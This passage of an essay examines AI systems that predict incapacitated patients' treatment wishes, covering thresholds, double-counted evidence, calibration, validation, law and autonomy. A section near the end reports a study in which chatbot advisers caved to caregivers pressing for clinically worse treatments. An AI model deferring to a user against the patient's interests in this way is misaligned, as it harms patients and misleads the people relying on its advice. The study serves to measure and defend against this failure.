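With k at 3, the threshold is 25%. The doctors should resuscitate him at 41% but not at just under 25%, so counting the Christmas dinner twice reverses the decision.

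| Withholding wanted resuscitation is | Threshold | Decision at 41% | Decision at just under 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | Withhold | Withhold |
| Twice as bad | 33% | Resuscitate | Withhold |
| Three times as bad | 25% | Resuscitate | Withhold |
| Five times as bad | 17% | Resuscitate | Resuscitate |

*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* supports treating the two mistakes differently, because a wrong do-not-resuscitate order can be irreversible, while doctors and relatives can still review the opposite mistake. The paper does not propose a value for the ratio k, and no study of accuracy could supply one. A man who dreaded a slow death on a ventilator might even put k below 1.

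The calculation also assumes that the daughter is equally accurate whatever her father wants. If relatives instead recognise 80% of the people who want resuscitation but only 50% of those who don't, they are still right 68% of the time overall, but the daughter's "no" lowers the estimate to 37.5%. If they recognise 56% of those who want it and 86% of those who don't, the overall accuracy is again 68%, but the estimate is about 43%. Studies of surrogates would be more useful if they reported the two rates separately.

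### When several sources share an error

The son may be partly repeating his sister and partly using his own judgement. If there is a 50% chance that he is only repeating her, and he otherwise judges independently with the same accuracy, the estimate is about 36%. Even a 1% chance that he is repeating her raises it back above the threshold, to 25.2%. A decision that depends on a difference this small needs better evidence.

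Relatives can also make the same mistake when they aren't relying on the same memory. A brother and sister may have learned their values from the same parents, so if both project those values onto their father, they are likely to misjudge him in the same way. An interviewer can reduce this problem by talking to them separately and asking each what their father said, when he said it and who else was there.

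Written records make double counting harder to notice. A doctor's note that the family thinks he would refuse resuscitation may be based on what the daughter said. If a language model hears from her directly and also reads the note, her email and her brother's text message, it could treat one remark at dinner as four independent reports. The estimate would then fall to about 7%. A system that combines evidence should record where each item came from and group items that have the same origin.

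A personalised predictor can cause the opposite error. As Marchegiani warns, it falls back on population patterns when the patient's records contain nothing relevant. If it therefore gives the man a 60% chance of wanting resuscitation, and the doctors combine this with the survey's 60% as though it were new evidence, they get 69%. They should instead run it with and without his records and use only the change. If it gives 70% with his records and 60% without them, the records have multiplied the odds by about 1.56, and the doctors should combine that figure with the survey. They would still have to check whether the change came from an email about the same Christmas dinner.

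### Calibration

*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates* gives the example of a family told that there is a 90% probability that comfort care matches the patient's wishes. That number is accurate only if about 90 of every 100 such predictions are right. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies in this way at every level of confidence. For example, among patients it gives a 20% chance of wanting resuscitation, about 20% do want it.

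Poor calibration is most dangerous near a threshold. If 35% of the patients given a 20% chance of wanting resuscitation actually want it, doctors who apply the 25% threshold will withhold it from the whole group when they should have given it. Researchers need many patients to detect such an error. If 10 of 50 patients in the 20% group want resuscitation, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Estimating the share to within five percentage points takes about 250 patients in that group alone.

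A calibrated predictor can still be useless for individuals. If 60% of people want resuscitation, predicting a 60% chance for everyone is perfectly calibrated but does not identify who wants it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in digital twins. In 12 reconstructed behavioural studies, the twins could reproduce average results while giving little information about which people differed from the average. Wang and colleagues then tried a political question whose answer a person's party should strongly predict. Newer models and richer personal information improved some results, but did not reliably reduce how many real people researchers would need to ask.

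Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling a set of artificial answers among the people they represent would leave the average unchanged. This suggests testing a preference predictor by shuffling its predictions among patients and checking how much its accuracy falls. Suppose that 60% of patients want resuscitation, and the predictor predicts "yes" for 60% of them and is correct for 70%. After shuffling, it should be correct for only 52%. If the accuracy hardly falls, its predictions contain very little information about individuals. The predictor also has to beat guessing "yes" for everyone, which would be correct 60% of the time here.

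Training can also spoil calibration. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates* proposes penalising a model more heavily in training for wrongly recommending a do-not-resuscitate order. With a penalty three times as large, a model trained in a standard way would report about 68% for a patient whose real chance of wanting resuscitation is 41%. Doctors who then applied the 25% threshold would count the harm twice and resuscitate anyone with more than a 10% chance of wanting it. It seems safer to train the model to report plain probabilities and apply the penalty once, when somebody makes the decision.

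The same paper suggests an audit to check that recommendation rates differ by less than 5% between demographic groups, but warns that forcing the rates to be equal without understanding why they differ could introduce new errors. The warning seems more important than the target, because if 60% of one group and 75% of another want resuscitation, a perfect predictor would fail the audit. A better check is whether, in each group, 30% of the patients predicted to have a 30% chance of wanting resuscitation do want it, though this would not reveal whether distrust of the hospital had shaped their wishes.

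### When to give a range or no answer

The figure of 41% looks more exact than it is. If the share of similar people who want resuscitation could be from 55% to 65%, and the daughter's accuracy from 60% to 76%, the estimate could be from 28% to 55%. A system should show the family that range. If withholding wanted resuscitation is three times as bad as giving unwanted resuscitation, the whole range lies above the threshold and the doctors don't need a more exact figure. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold of 50% falls inside the range, and the system should state that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

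Sometimes a range is not enough, and the system should decline to estimate a patient's personal preference. It should decline if removing the patient's records doesn't change the result, though it can still report what most people like him choose, as long as it labels the result that way. It should also decline if the patient is unlike anyone in its tests, or if he never had the kind of wish it predicts.

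Researchers should report how often a system declines to answer, because it can look accurate by answering only easy questions. If it answers 50 questions out of 100 and gets 45 right, its accuracy on those 50 is 90%. But if they were all questions on which nine people in ten refuse treatment, guessing "refuse" every time would do equally well. Researchers should also check which patients get no answer. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates* notes that hospital records often contain less about the preferences of marginalised patients. A system that declines when records are thin would therefore decline most often for them.

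Declining doesn't postpone the decision. If the man's heart stops tonight, the doctors will either try to restart it or not, and they will follow the hospital's usual practice unless somebody else decides.

### Why nobody can confirm a prediction

Testing calibration requires knowing what the patients wanted, which is usually impossible for the patients who matter most. Earp and colleagues give four reasons. There may be no record of what a patient wanted or thought about the question before losing capacity. He cannot confirm the answer now, although his present attitudes may give clues and deserve attention in their own right. Nobody can ask him later if doctors withhold treatment and he dies, or if he never regains capacity. If he does recover, the illness or its treatment may have changed him, so his answer may differ from the one he would have given before.

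Earp and colleagues point out that these problems affect every way of predicting a patient's wishes, including asking his daughter. Changing the standard from substituted judgment to best interests would not remove the uncertainty about what he wanted.

Comparing the available methods requires a standard to score them against, and the choice of standard can favour one method. Suppose researchers score a survey-based predictor and a man's wife by how well each predicts his answers to a questionnaire. The predictor has an advantage because it learned from other people's answers to the same questions. His wife may be thinking of how he behaved when his own father was dying, which could make her worse at predicting his questionnaire answers but better at predicting what he would choose in a real emergency.

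### Tests that stand in for the missing answer

The usual substitute is to score predictions against competent people's answers about imaginary illnesses, as the studies of relatives did. Researchers can do this with thousands of people and ask them again later to see how consistent they are. But these people are well and may choose differently when the illness is real. If a predictor is both trained and scored on imaginary choices, researchers could miss the errors this causes.

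Applying the results to incapacitated patients requires the further assumption that the predictor works as well for them as for the people it was tested on. Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used a correction from one group to adjust predictions about another group whose real answers they did not have. They treated the result as agreement with the first group, not as measured accuracy in the second. A hospital should describe a predictor tested on healthy volunteers just as cautiously.

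Researchers can get closer to real choices by first testing models on less serious events. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) describes a proposal to test whether a model can predict how people will react to exam results, job outcomes or minor health news. Researchers can then compare the prediction with what the person says after the event. Success would show that the model can foresee some changes of outlook, but the model might still fail to predict how someone would feel after waking up on a ventilator.

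Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people who turn out to have been close to losing capacity. A week before a risky operation, a researcher could record what patients want, then test whether a model can predict those wishes from older data. The researcher would have to hide any later notes that mention the recorded wish, or the model could copy it. This test uses people who are really ill, but even their recent wishes can go out of date, and the test leaves out people who lose capacity without warning, like the man from the motorcycle crash.

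Patients who recover can say whether they are glad about what doctors did. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish that later view from what the patient would have chosen at the time. Their example draws on Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal of a heart transplant made news in 2008. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad. If she had died after refusing, nobody could have asked her. Wilkinson and colleagues add that being allowed to refuse may have helped her change her mind, and that she might have stayed opposed if doctors had forced the operation on her. That she was glad at 18 therefore doesn't show that she would have been glad of a forced transplant.

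Treatment can change what people later prefer. Some come to identify with the choice someone made for them, while others regret whichever option they got. Suppose 60% of a group of patients wanted resuscitation beforehand, but 80% of the group are glad of it afterwards. A predictor that predicts "yes" for everyone would look 80% accurate when tested against their later reports, but it was right about only 60% of their earlier wishes.

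When people cannot report what they feel, researchers can check whether separate measures agree. Suppose two pain measures each detect 80% of painful events and give false alarms for 20% of harmless ones. If half of the events are painful and the measures' errors are independent, there is a 94% chance of pain when both are positive. If they always make the same errors, perhaps because both respond to being startled, the second measure adds no information and the chance stays at 80%. Even when the measures agree, they may be detecting alertness or fear rather than pain.

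Researchers can also test a system on data that contain no answer, as Gorenshtein and colleagues did with EEG recordings of patients who had heard no commands. For a preference predictor, they could replace the patient's messages with a stranger's, or delete everything he wrote that is relevant to illness or dependence. If the predictor still gives a confident personal answer with reasons, it is making up the reasons. Passing this test shows only that a system avoids confident answers when it lacks evidence, and it may still misinterpret real evidence.

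### Infants and people who will never have capacity

For a newborn, one of these tests is impossible and the others leave a great deal open.

| Test | What researchers can do for a newborn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary illnesses | Ask adults what they would want for a baby | What the baby prefers |
| Wishes recorded before incapacity | Nothing, because she has never had any | Whether any prediction of a wish is right |
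| Reports after recovery | Ask her years later whether she is glad of the treatment | What the babies who died would have said |
| Agreement between measures | Compare her face, heart rate and EEG | Whether the shared response is unpleasant for her |
| Data with no signal | Use silent recordings and pretend heel pricks | Whether a real response comes with any feeling |

A newborn treated in 2026 could not give an adult's answer until about 2044. By then her upbringing and the treatment will have shaped what she thinks, and intensive care will probably have changed. Wilkinson and colleagues suspect that predictions for very young patients will be too uncertain to be useful.

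Wilkinson and colleagues are even more sceptical about predicting the preferences of people who will never have capacity. Researchers cannot wait for a man of forty with a profound disability to give a considered view of a hip operation, and no adult with capacity was ever in his position as a child. A model could learn from people without his disability, but they doubt that those people's preferences develop in the same way as his. They think predictions of what such patients would autonomously choose are likely to be inappropriate, and that doctors should decide by the patient's best interests and give some weight to what the patient wants now.

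A more modest prediction would be testable. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest predicting what a person will want at a later time when they still lack capacity, such as whether a young person with a moderate cognitive impairment will regret missing an operation. Staff could predict whether the forty-year-old man will choose music tomorrow, then offer it to him. For the newborn, they could predict whether holding her will lower her heart rate during the next heel prick. These tests check predictions about comfort and simple wants, but they don't make the decision about prolonging the newborn's life any less uncertain.

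### Hospital use and the Harborview plan

In October 2025, *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates* reported that no hospital had yet used an AI surrogate in clinical practice. No hospital appears to have announced using one since, although one could be trying it without announcing it. In September 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the technology for a children's version did not exist.

Hospitals do use AI near the end of life for other purposes. *The AI ‘heat map’ driving Mayo’s palliative care expansion*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a Mayo Clinic tool that flags patients who may benefit from palliative care. In a randomised trial there, timely referrals rose by 44% and readmissions within 60 days fell by 25%. The tool identifies needs such as pain or an exhausted carer, and doesn't predict which treatment a patient would choose. It is also much easier to test than a preference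 predictor, because a hospital can count referrals and readmissions.

Harborview Medical Center in Seattle is planning to test a preference predictor. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates*, Muhammad Ahmad, who works there, calls for trials in simulation before any real use and accepts that the right conclusion may be to use no such system. A test at Harborview that compares predictions with patients' own answers can include only patients who survive and become able to answer.

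Suppose the team makes predictions for 100 patients, 40 of them later answer, and 32 of those answers match the predictions. The reported accuracy would be 80%, but the accuracy across all 100 patients could be anything from 32% to 92%, depending on the 60 who died or never regained the ability to answer. The missing patients would probably be older and more badly injured, and these are the patients for whom doctors would most want a prediction. They would also include most of those who wanted resuscitation and did not get it, so the test would rarely detect that mistake, even though the 25% threshold is based on it being three times as bad as the opposite one.

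The team could reduce this problem by finalizing every prediction before anyone knows who will recover, and by publishing how many patients never answered. They could also ask relatives to predict the same patients' answers. If the system was more accurate than the relatives for the 40 patients who could answer, that would be useful evidence about people who recover, but only weak evidence about the other 60.

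## Using the estimate in a decision

A hospital's software might one day report a 70% chance that the man from the motorcycle crash would refuse further treatment. How his doctors could use that figure depends partly on where the hospital is, because laws differ in how much weight they give an incapacitated person's likely wishes.

### Substituted judgment in the United States

Each American state has its own rules, but most let a relative, usually the spouse first, decide as the patient would have. The man's wife therefore has to work out what he would have chosen, and a prediction is evidence about that.

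If the case reaches a court, the evidence may have to be much stronger. A truck crash in 1993 left Robert Wendland conscious but severely disabled. His wife wanted to stop his tube feeding because he had told her and his brother that he would not want to live in such a state. His mother objected. In 2001 California's Supreme Court held that stopping would require clear and convincing evidence, either that he would have refused the feeding in that condition or that stopping was in his best interests. The court found that his remarks did not meet this standard. A 70% prediction would surely fail the same test, since it leaves a 30% chance that the man wants treatment.

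The woman with dementia told her daughter what she wanted, so a prediction of her preferences adds little, though it might help settle whether her request covered antibiotics. Her humming matters mainly if it gives reason to doubt what she meant.

Some courts have tried to apply substituted judgment to people who never had capacity. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts approved withholding chemotherapy from Joseph Saikewicz, a man of 67 with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability. The judges considered what he would have chosen if he could have understood his situation, including that he would never understand why the treatment hurt. Anyone judging his best interests would also have considered this, because it concerns how chemotherapy would affect him. In 1981 New York's highest court refused to apply substituted judgment to John Storar, who had a similar disability and cancer.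 The judges quoted an expert who compared asking what Storar would have chosen to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?"

Substituted judgment does not apply to the newborn for the same reason. She has no values of her own to apply, and facts about her pain and prognosis are considered under the best-interests standard. Funer and Hempeler therefore use that standard for patients who have never been competent.

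### Best interests in England and Wales

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, best interests is the test for everyone the Act covers who lacks capacity. Whoever decides must look beyond a doctor's opinion of what is good for the patient and consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced their decision. They must also consult relatives and carers where practicable. In 2013 the Supreme Court explained that the purpose is to consider matters from the patient's point of view, although the patient's wishes need not prevail.

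An English case closely resembles that of the man from the crash. Paul Briggs, a police officer, was riding his motorcycle to work in 2015 when a car hit him, and he remained in a minimally conscious state. He had signed nothing, but his wife and other relatives described his values and things he had said. In 2016 a judge decided that he would not have consented to further tube feeding, so stopping it was in his best interests. Although the English court used a best-interests standard, it gave more effect to Briggs's likely wishes than the California court had given to Wendland's, which shows that the amount of proof a court demands can matter more than the name of the standard.

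In England, being married to the man would not in itself give his wife the right to decide for him. Unless he had given her a power of attorney for health, or a court had appointed her, the doctor in charge would normally decide after consulting her. A prediction would be one more thing for the doctor to consider.

The woman's remark would not bind her doctors either, because an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed. The remark would count as a past wish and her humming as a sign of present feelings. The Act does not rank one above the other. Most of the Act applies only to people aged 16 or over, which excludes the newborn. Her parents would usually decide with her doctors, and if they disagreed, the High Court could decide based on her best interests.

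### The UN committee's alternative

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the best-interests standard for adults. Its General Comment No. 1 (2014) interprets the UN disability convention as requiring states to support people in making their own decisions. If significant efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, the comment says that the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace a judgement of best interests. The comment is influential but not legally binding. The United Kingdom has ratified the convention, but the United States has only signed it.

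Under this approach, those deciding for the man must test whether he can answer before they predict what he would want. If he can't, they can use his wife's account and his own messages to interpret his will. A prediction based on the choices of other 35-year-old men is harder to call an interpretation of his will, though it might help his wife question her assumptions.

The woman's case is difficult because her earlier request and her present enjoyment both seem to count. The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposes reading "will" as a person's lasting convictions and "preferences" as their present inclinations, which would give her convictions more weight when the two conflict. The committee does not settle the matter. For the newborn, the convention makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, so under all three approaches decision-makers assess her interests instead of predicting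 her choice.

### Whether a correct prediction respects autonomy

Supporters of AI predictors often present them as a way to respect a patient's autonomy. In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) objects that giving patients the treatment they would have preferred is not the same as respecting their autonomy. *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs one of his arguments, which concerns patients who can still decide. If acting on someone's presumed values were enough, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo on a good guess that she would prefer it. That would be wrong however good the guess, so respecting autonomy cannot just be a matter of guessing correctly.

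Earp and colleagues agree that respecting someone takes more than satisfying their preferences, but they think the placebo example fails. The doctor could ask the competent patient, whose own choice takes priority, whereas an unconscious patient has no current choice to override. In their view, respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and a decision based on the patient's earlier values respects it more than one based only on other people's view of the patient's interests. They add that if respect required explicit, specific consent at the time, even advance directives would not meet that standard, because nobody can foresee every situation.

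This answers the placebo example, but Annoni is still right that a correct prediction is not a decision by the patient. If the man's wife knows how he would have voted in an election and fills in his ballot that way, he still has not voted. Funer and Hempeler quote a similar point from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who regard signing a directive as an act that has an effect beyond supplying evidence of a preference. But an election can go ahead without the man's vote, while somebody has to decide about his treatment, and using his values to do so seems more respectful than ignoring them.

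McFarland (2025) gives another argument that AI tools are compatible with autonomy, pointing out that psychotherapy patients are more willing to disclose personal information to AI systems. People might therefore be more candid in the evidence a predictor uses. Consent would also matter more, because people may tell a machine things they never meant a hospital to use.

The two sides could support many of the same uses, since Annoni accepts that predictors might help honour a patient's identity and ease the burden on relatives. Their disagreement matters most if a prediction conflicts with what the man's wife believes he would want. The prediction might overrule her if it carried the authority of his own choice, but if it is only evidence, she can answer it with better evidence, such as a conversation that was not in the system's data.

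### Predictions within best-interests decisions

Some critics object that predictors rely on impersonal information. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, argue that even if a very strong version of this objection were correct, predictors could still improve the accuracy, consistency and speed of best-interests decisions, which are common in intensive care. They call this use a "safe harbour" in which developers could resolve technical questions with less controversy.

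Information about other people does seem more appropriate here. Funer and Hempeler describe the standard as relying on what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances. If an unconscious patient has no relatives and no useful records, a good survey showing that 85% of people who have lived with her condition would accept an operation is better evidence of that preference than one tired doctor's intuition.

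But what most people prefer is not always good for a particular patient. If the survey had asked healthy people who underestimate life with a disability, applying its results consistently would repeat their mistake in every ward. Under the English Act, a doctor could not use the result as a reason not to consult the man's wife. For the newborn, a survey of adults' treatment choices would still leave out most of what her parents need, including forecasts of her pain, survival and later abilities, and someone would then have to justify the weight given to each.

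### The choices that arise in intensive care

Hospitals still do not use preference predictors. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) blame poor design rather than the ethical objections. Developers have treated predictors as elaborate copies of advance directives, which give a few broad preferences for every setting and do not account for how quickly decisions arise or who takes part in them. Ferrario and colleagues call this the "substitutive design fallacy" and illustrate it with neuro-intensive care, the treatment of severe brain injuries and illnesses.

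A prediction that the man would "refuse life support" doesn't fit any of the decisions in his treatment well. In the first hours, surgeons might have had to decide whether to remove part of his skull to relieve pressure. The prediction fits that decision worst, because nobody knew then how far he would recover. A week or two later, doctors might have asked about a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck for a breathing tube. At five weeks, they are asking whether to continue treatment at all.

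In *A case for preference-sensitive decision timelines to aid shared decision-making*, Göcking, Gloeckler and colleagues (2023) propose mapping the points in treatment at which a patient's preferences should affect what doctors do. Their example, for a type of bleeding around the brain, draws on guidelines and interviews with patients, relatives and clinicians. A hospital could use such a map to decide which preferences a predictor needs to estimate, and by when.

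Preferences about treatment also depend on the outcome. *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome* found that patients who were asked afterwards mainly agreed with their treatment if they had recovered well. It would therefore be more useful to estimate which outcomes the man would accept and let doctors update the prognosis separately. Suppose he would want treatment if he had at least a 20% chance of recognising his children. If doctors put that chance at 40% on the first day and 10% after five weeks, the same preference supports surgery at first and stopping treatment later.

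### Helping people decide while they can

Funer and Hempeler would put more effort into helping people make decisions before they lose capacity. They describe websites that help people explore their values and record their wishes, and an app that simulates future states of health so users can react to them. Hospital software can remind doctors to start a conversation about these wishes and can share the resulting document with other hospitals.

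A predictor could help here too, by drafting answers that the person then corrects. This largely avoids the problem of authority, because someone who reviews and signs the draft has made a decision. People may accept whatever the software suggests, as some participants may have done when training ACPAgent, the experimental program for resuscitation decisions. The software should therefore ask for their own answer before showing its prediction, and a doctor should discuss any difference with them.

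Even a clearly expressed wish can be missing from a patient's orders. The review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' records agreed with their expressed end-of-life preferences only 30.2% of the time. For patients like these, recording their stated wishes would help more than a better prediction.

Earp and colleagues reply that decades of promoting advance directives have had limited success, and that many people will still lose capacity without one. That is a good reason to develop both. Neither a planning website nor a signed form can help the newborn, and the man from the crash had little reason to look for either at 35.

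### Numbers, families and hospitals

A figure like 70% looks like an answer, and some critics to whom Earp and colleagues respond fear that distressed relatives will find it hard to reject. Others worry that relatives who disagree will feel obliged to prove the system wrong. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* adds that clinicians might feel bound by a prediction, because courts have given substituted judgment priority over best interests.

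Earp and colleagues answer that families could choose not to use the system, and that doctors already expect relatives to give reasons. They concede that even an optional tool might pressure families, and they suggest measuring this in small studies first. The danger is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet. A trial could show some families the number and others only the evidence behind it, then compare how often each group departs from the prediction when they have good reason to.

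People can also steer a prediction by choosing what the system sees. The man's six remarks about dependence put his chance of refusing life support at about 92%. Suppose he also made six equally strong remarks that suggest he would accept it. The full record would then put the chance at 50%, but a brother who uploads only the first six remarks would still get 92%. The brother may not be trying to deceive anyone, because those could be the only conversations he remembers.

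A hospital's own interests could influence how it uses a predictor. Refolo and colleagues describe interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates, of whom 21 supported predictors. One concern raised was that hospitals might use them to limit expensive treatment. A hospital could do this without altering the model, by running it only when a family wants treatment to continue. It would then challenge families who ask for too much treatment but never those who ask for too little.

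### When the model agrees with whoever is speaking

Chatbots tend to agree with the person using them, which is a particular problem when that person is speaking for somebody else. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues tested this in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (October 2026), using 450 simulated cases split equally between older adults, children and animals. Each model played a doctor or vet advising a caregiver, and another model played the caregiver. In each conversation, the caregiver either asked neutral follow-up questions or kept requesting a treatment that clinical sources showed to be worse for the patient.

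The models usually gave appropriate advice at first. The table covers only cases in which a model's first answer to the neutral question was appropriate, and shows the share of those cases in which the model provided inappropriate care by the fifth reply.

| Model | Neutral caregiver | Caregiver wants the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
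| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Much of the change came early. When a caregiver wanted the worse option, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases in its first reply and in 42.0% by its second. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-reducing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while still mentioning the clinical objections.

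Mishra and colleagues also took 112 cases about older adults and had either the patient or the patient's adult child ask for the same worse option. Compared with neutral conversations, inappropriate advice rose by 35.4 percentage points when the patient asked and 33.4 when the child did. The difference between the two increases was well within the range of chance. A good adviser shouldn't recommend the worse option to either of them, but a competent patient is entitled to choose it for himself, and his child isn't entitled to choose it for him.

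When a caregiver pressed for the worse option, the models seldom asked about the patient's preferences or recommended checking them. They did so in 12.6% of their first inappropriate replies and in 17.5% of the final replies in conversations where the advice stayed appropriate.

The size of the effect is uncertain because another language model judged the advice, and the caregivers were simulated and unusually persistent. Two medical trainees also reviewed a subset of the advice and saw the same pattern, but the effect was smaller. In that subset, pressing for the worse option raised the failure rate by 46.7 points in the model's ratings and by 20.0 and 16.7 points in the trainees' ratings. The study tested advice about treatment, so applying its results to systems that estimate preferences is an extrapolation, but a chatbot that learned about the woman with dementia by talking to her daughter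 could easily fail in the same way.

Telling the models to put the patient first helped only partly. In the children's cases, when the caregiver had an assigned manner of speaking and wanted the worse option, this instruction reduced the failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A hospital should therefore test its own system by giving it the same patient record twice, once with a daughter who wants antibiotics and once with a daughter who doesn't. If the estimate changes even though neither daughter offers new evidence about her mother, the system is responding to what the daughter wants.

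### Safeguards

The man's wife should be able to see the evidence before she sees any number. A search tool like the one Marchegiani proposed would show her his exact words and their dates. It should also list the sources it didn't have and show who supplied each remark, so that she can notice that his brother uploaded only half of the conversation. She and the doctor could each write down their own view before seeing the prediction, which would make it easier to tell whether it had changed their minds. The hospital should decide in advance which patients it will run the system for, and then run it for them whatever their families want.

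One named person should make the decision and record the reasons, including why they followed the estimate or departed from it. The law determines who that person is. In many American states it would be the man's wife, and in England it would often be his doctor. The system's recommendation should never be a sufficient reason on its own, because nobody can question a system about what it overlooked.

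When the evidence is weak, doctors can often choose a treatment they can later stop. In a time-limited trial, the family and doctors agree how long to continue, what would count as improvement and what they will do if the patient doesn't improve. Dong Chang and colleagues studied three Californian hospitals that trained intensive care doctors to use such trials. In 2021 they reported that the typical stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days after the training, with no rise in hospital deaths. They compared periods before and after the training, so something else may have contributed.

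Such a trial is harder to reverse than it sounds. The sociologists Jenny and Celia Kitzinger found that families of people with severe brain injuries sometimes felt that a "window of opportunity" for death had closed. A patient who needs a ventilator in the second week may breathe unaided by the sixth, and stopping treatment then means withdrawing food and water, which many relatives find much harder. The man's doctors should explain this to his wife before the trial begins. They should also count any pain and distress during the trial against it, especially for the newborn, who may gain nothing from another month of needles if she then dies.

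When a person's responses change, the team should stop relying on the estimate until they have reviewed it. If the man begins to squeeze his wife's hand on request, they should test the squeeze with questions his wife can't hear and, if it proves reliable, start asking him what he wants. If the woman stops humming and cries out whenever carers move her, they should look for pain and reconsider their view of her comfort. If the newborn's heart rate no longer settles when her mother holds her, her doctors should find out why before relying on last week's plan. The nurse or carer who sees the person every day will usually notice a change first, and should be able to call for a review without waiting for the software to detect it.
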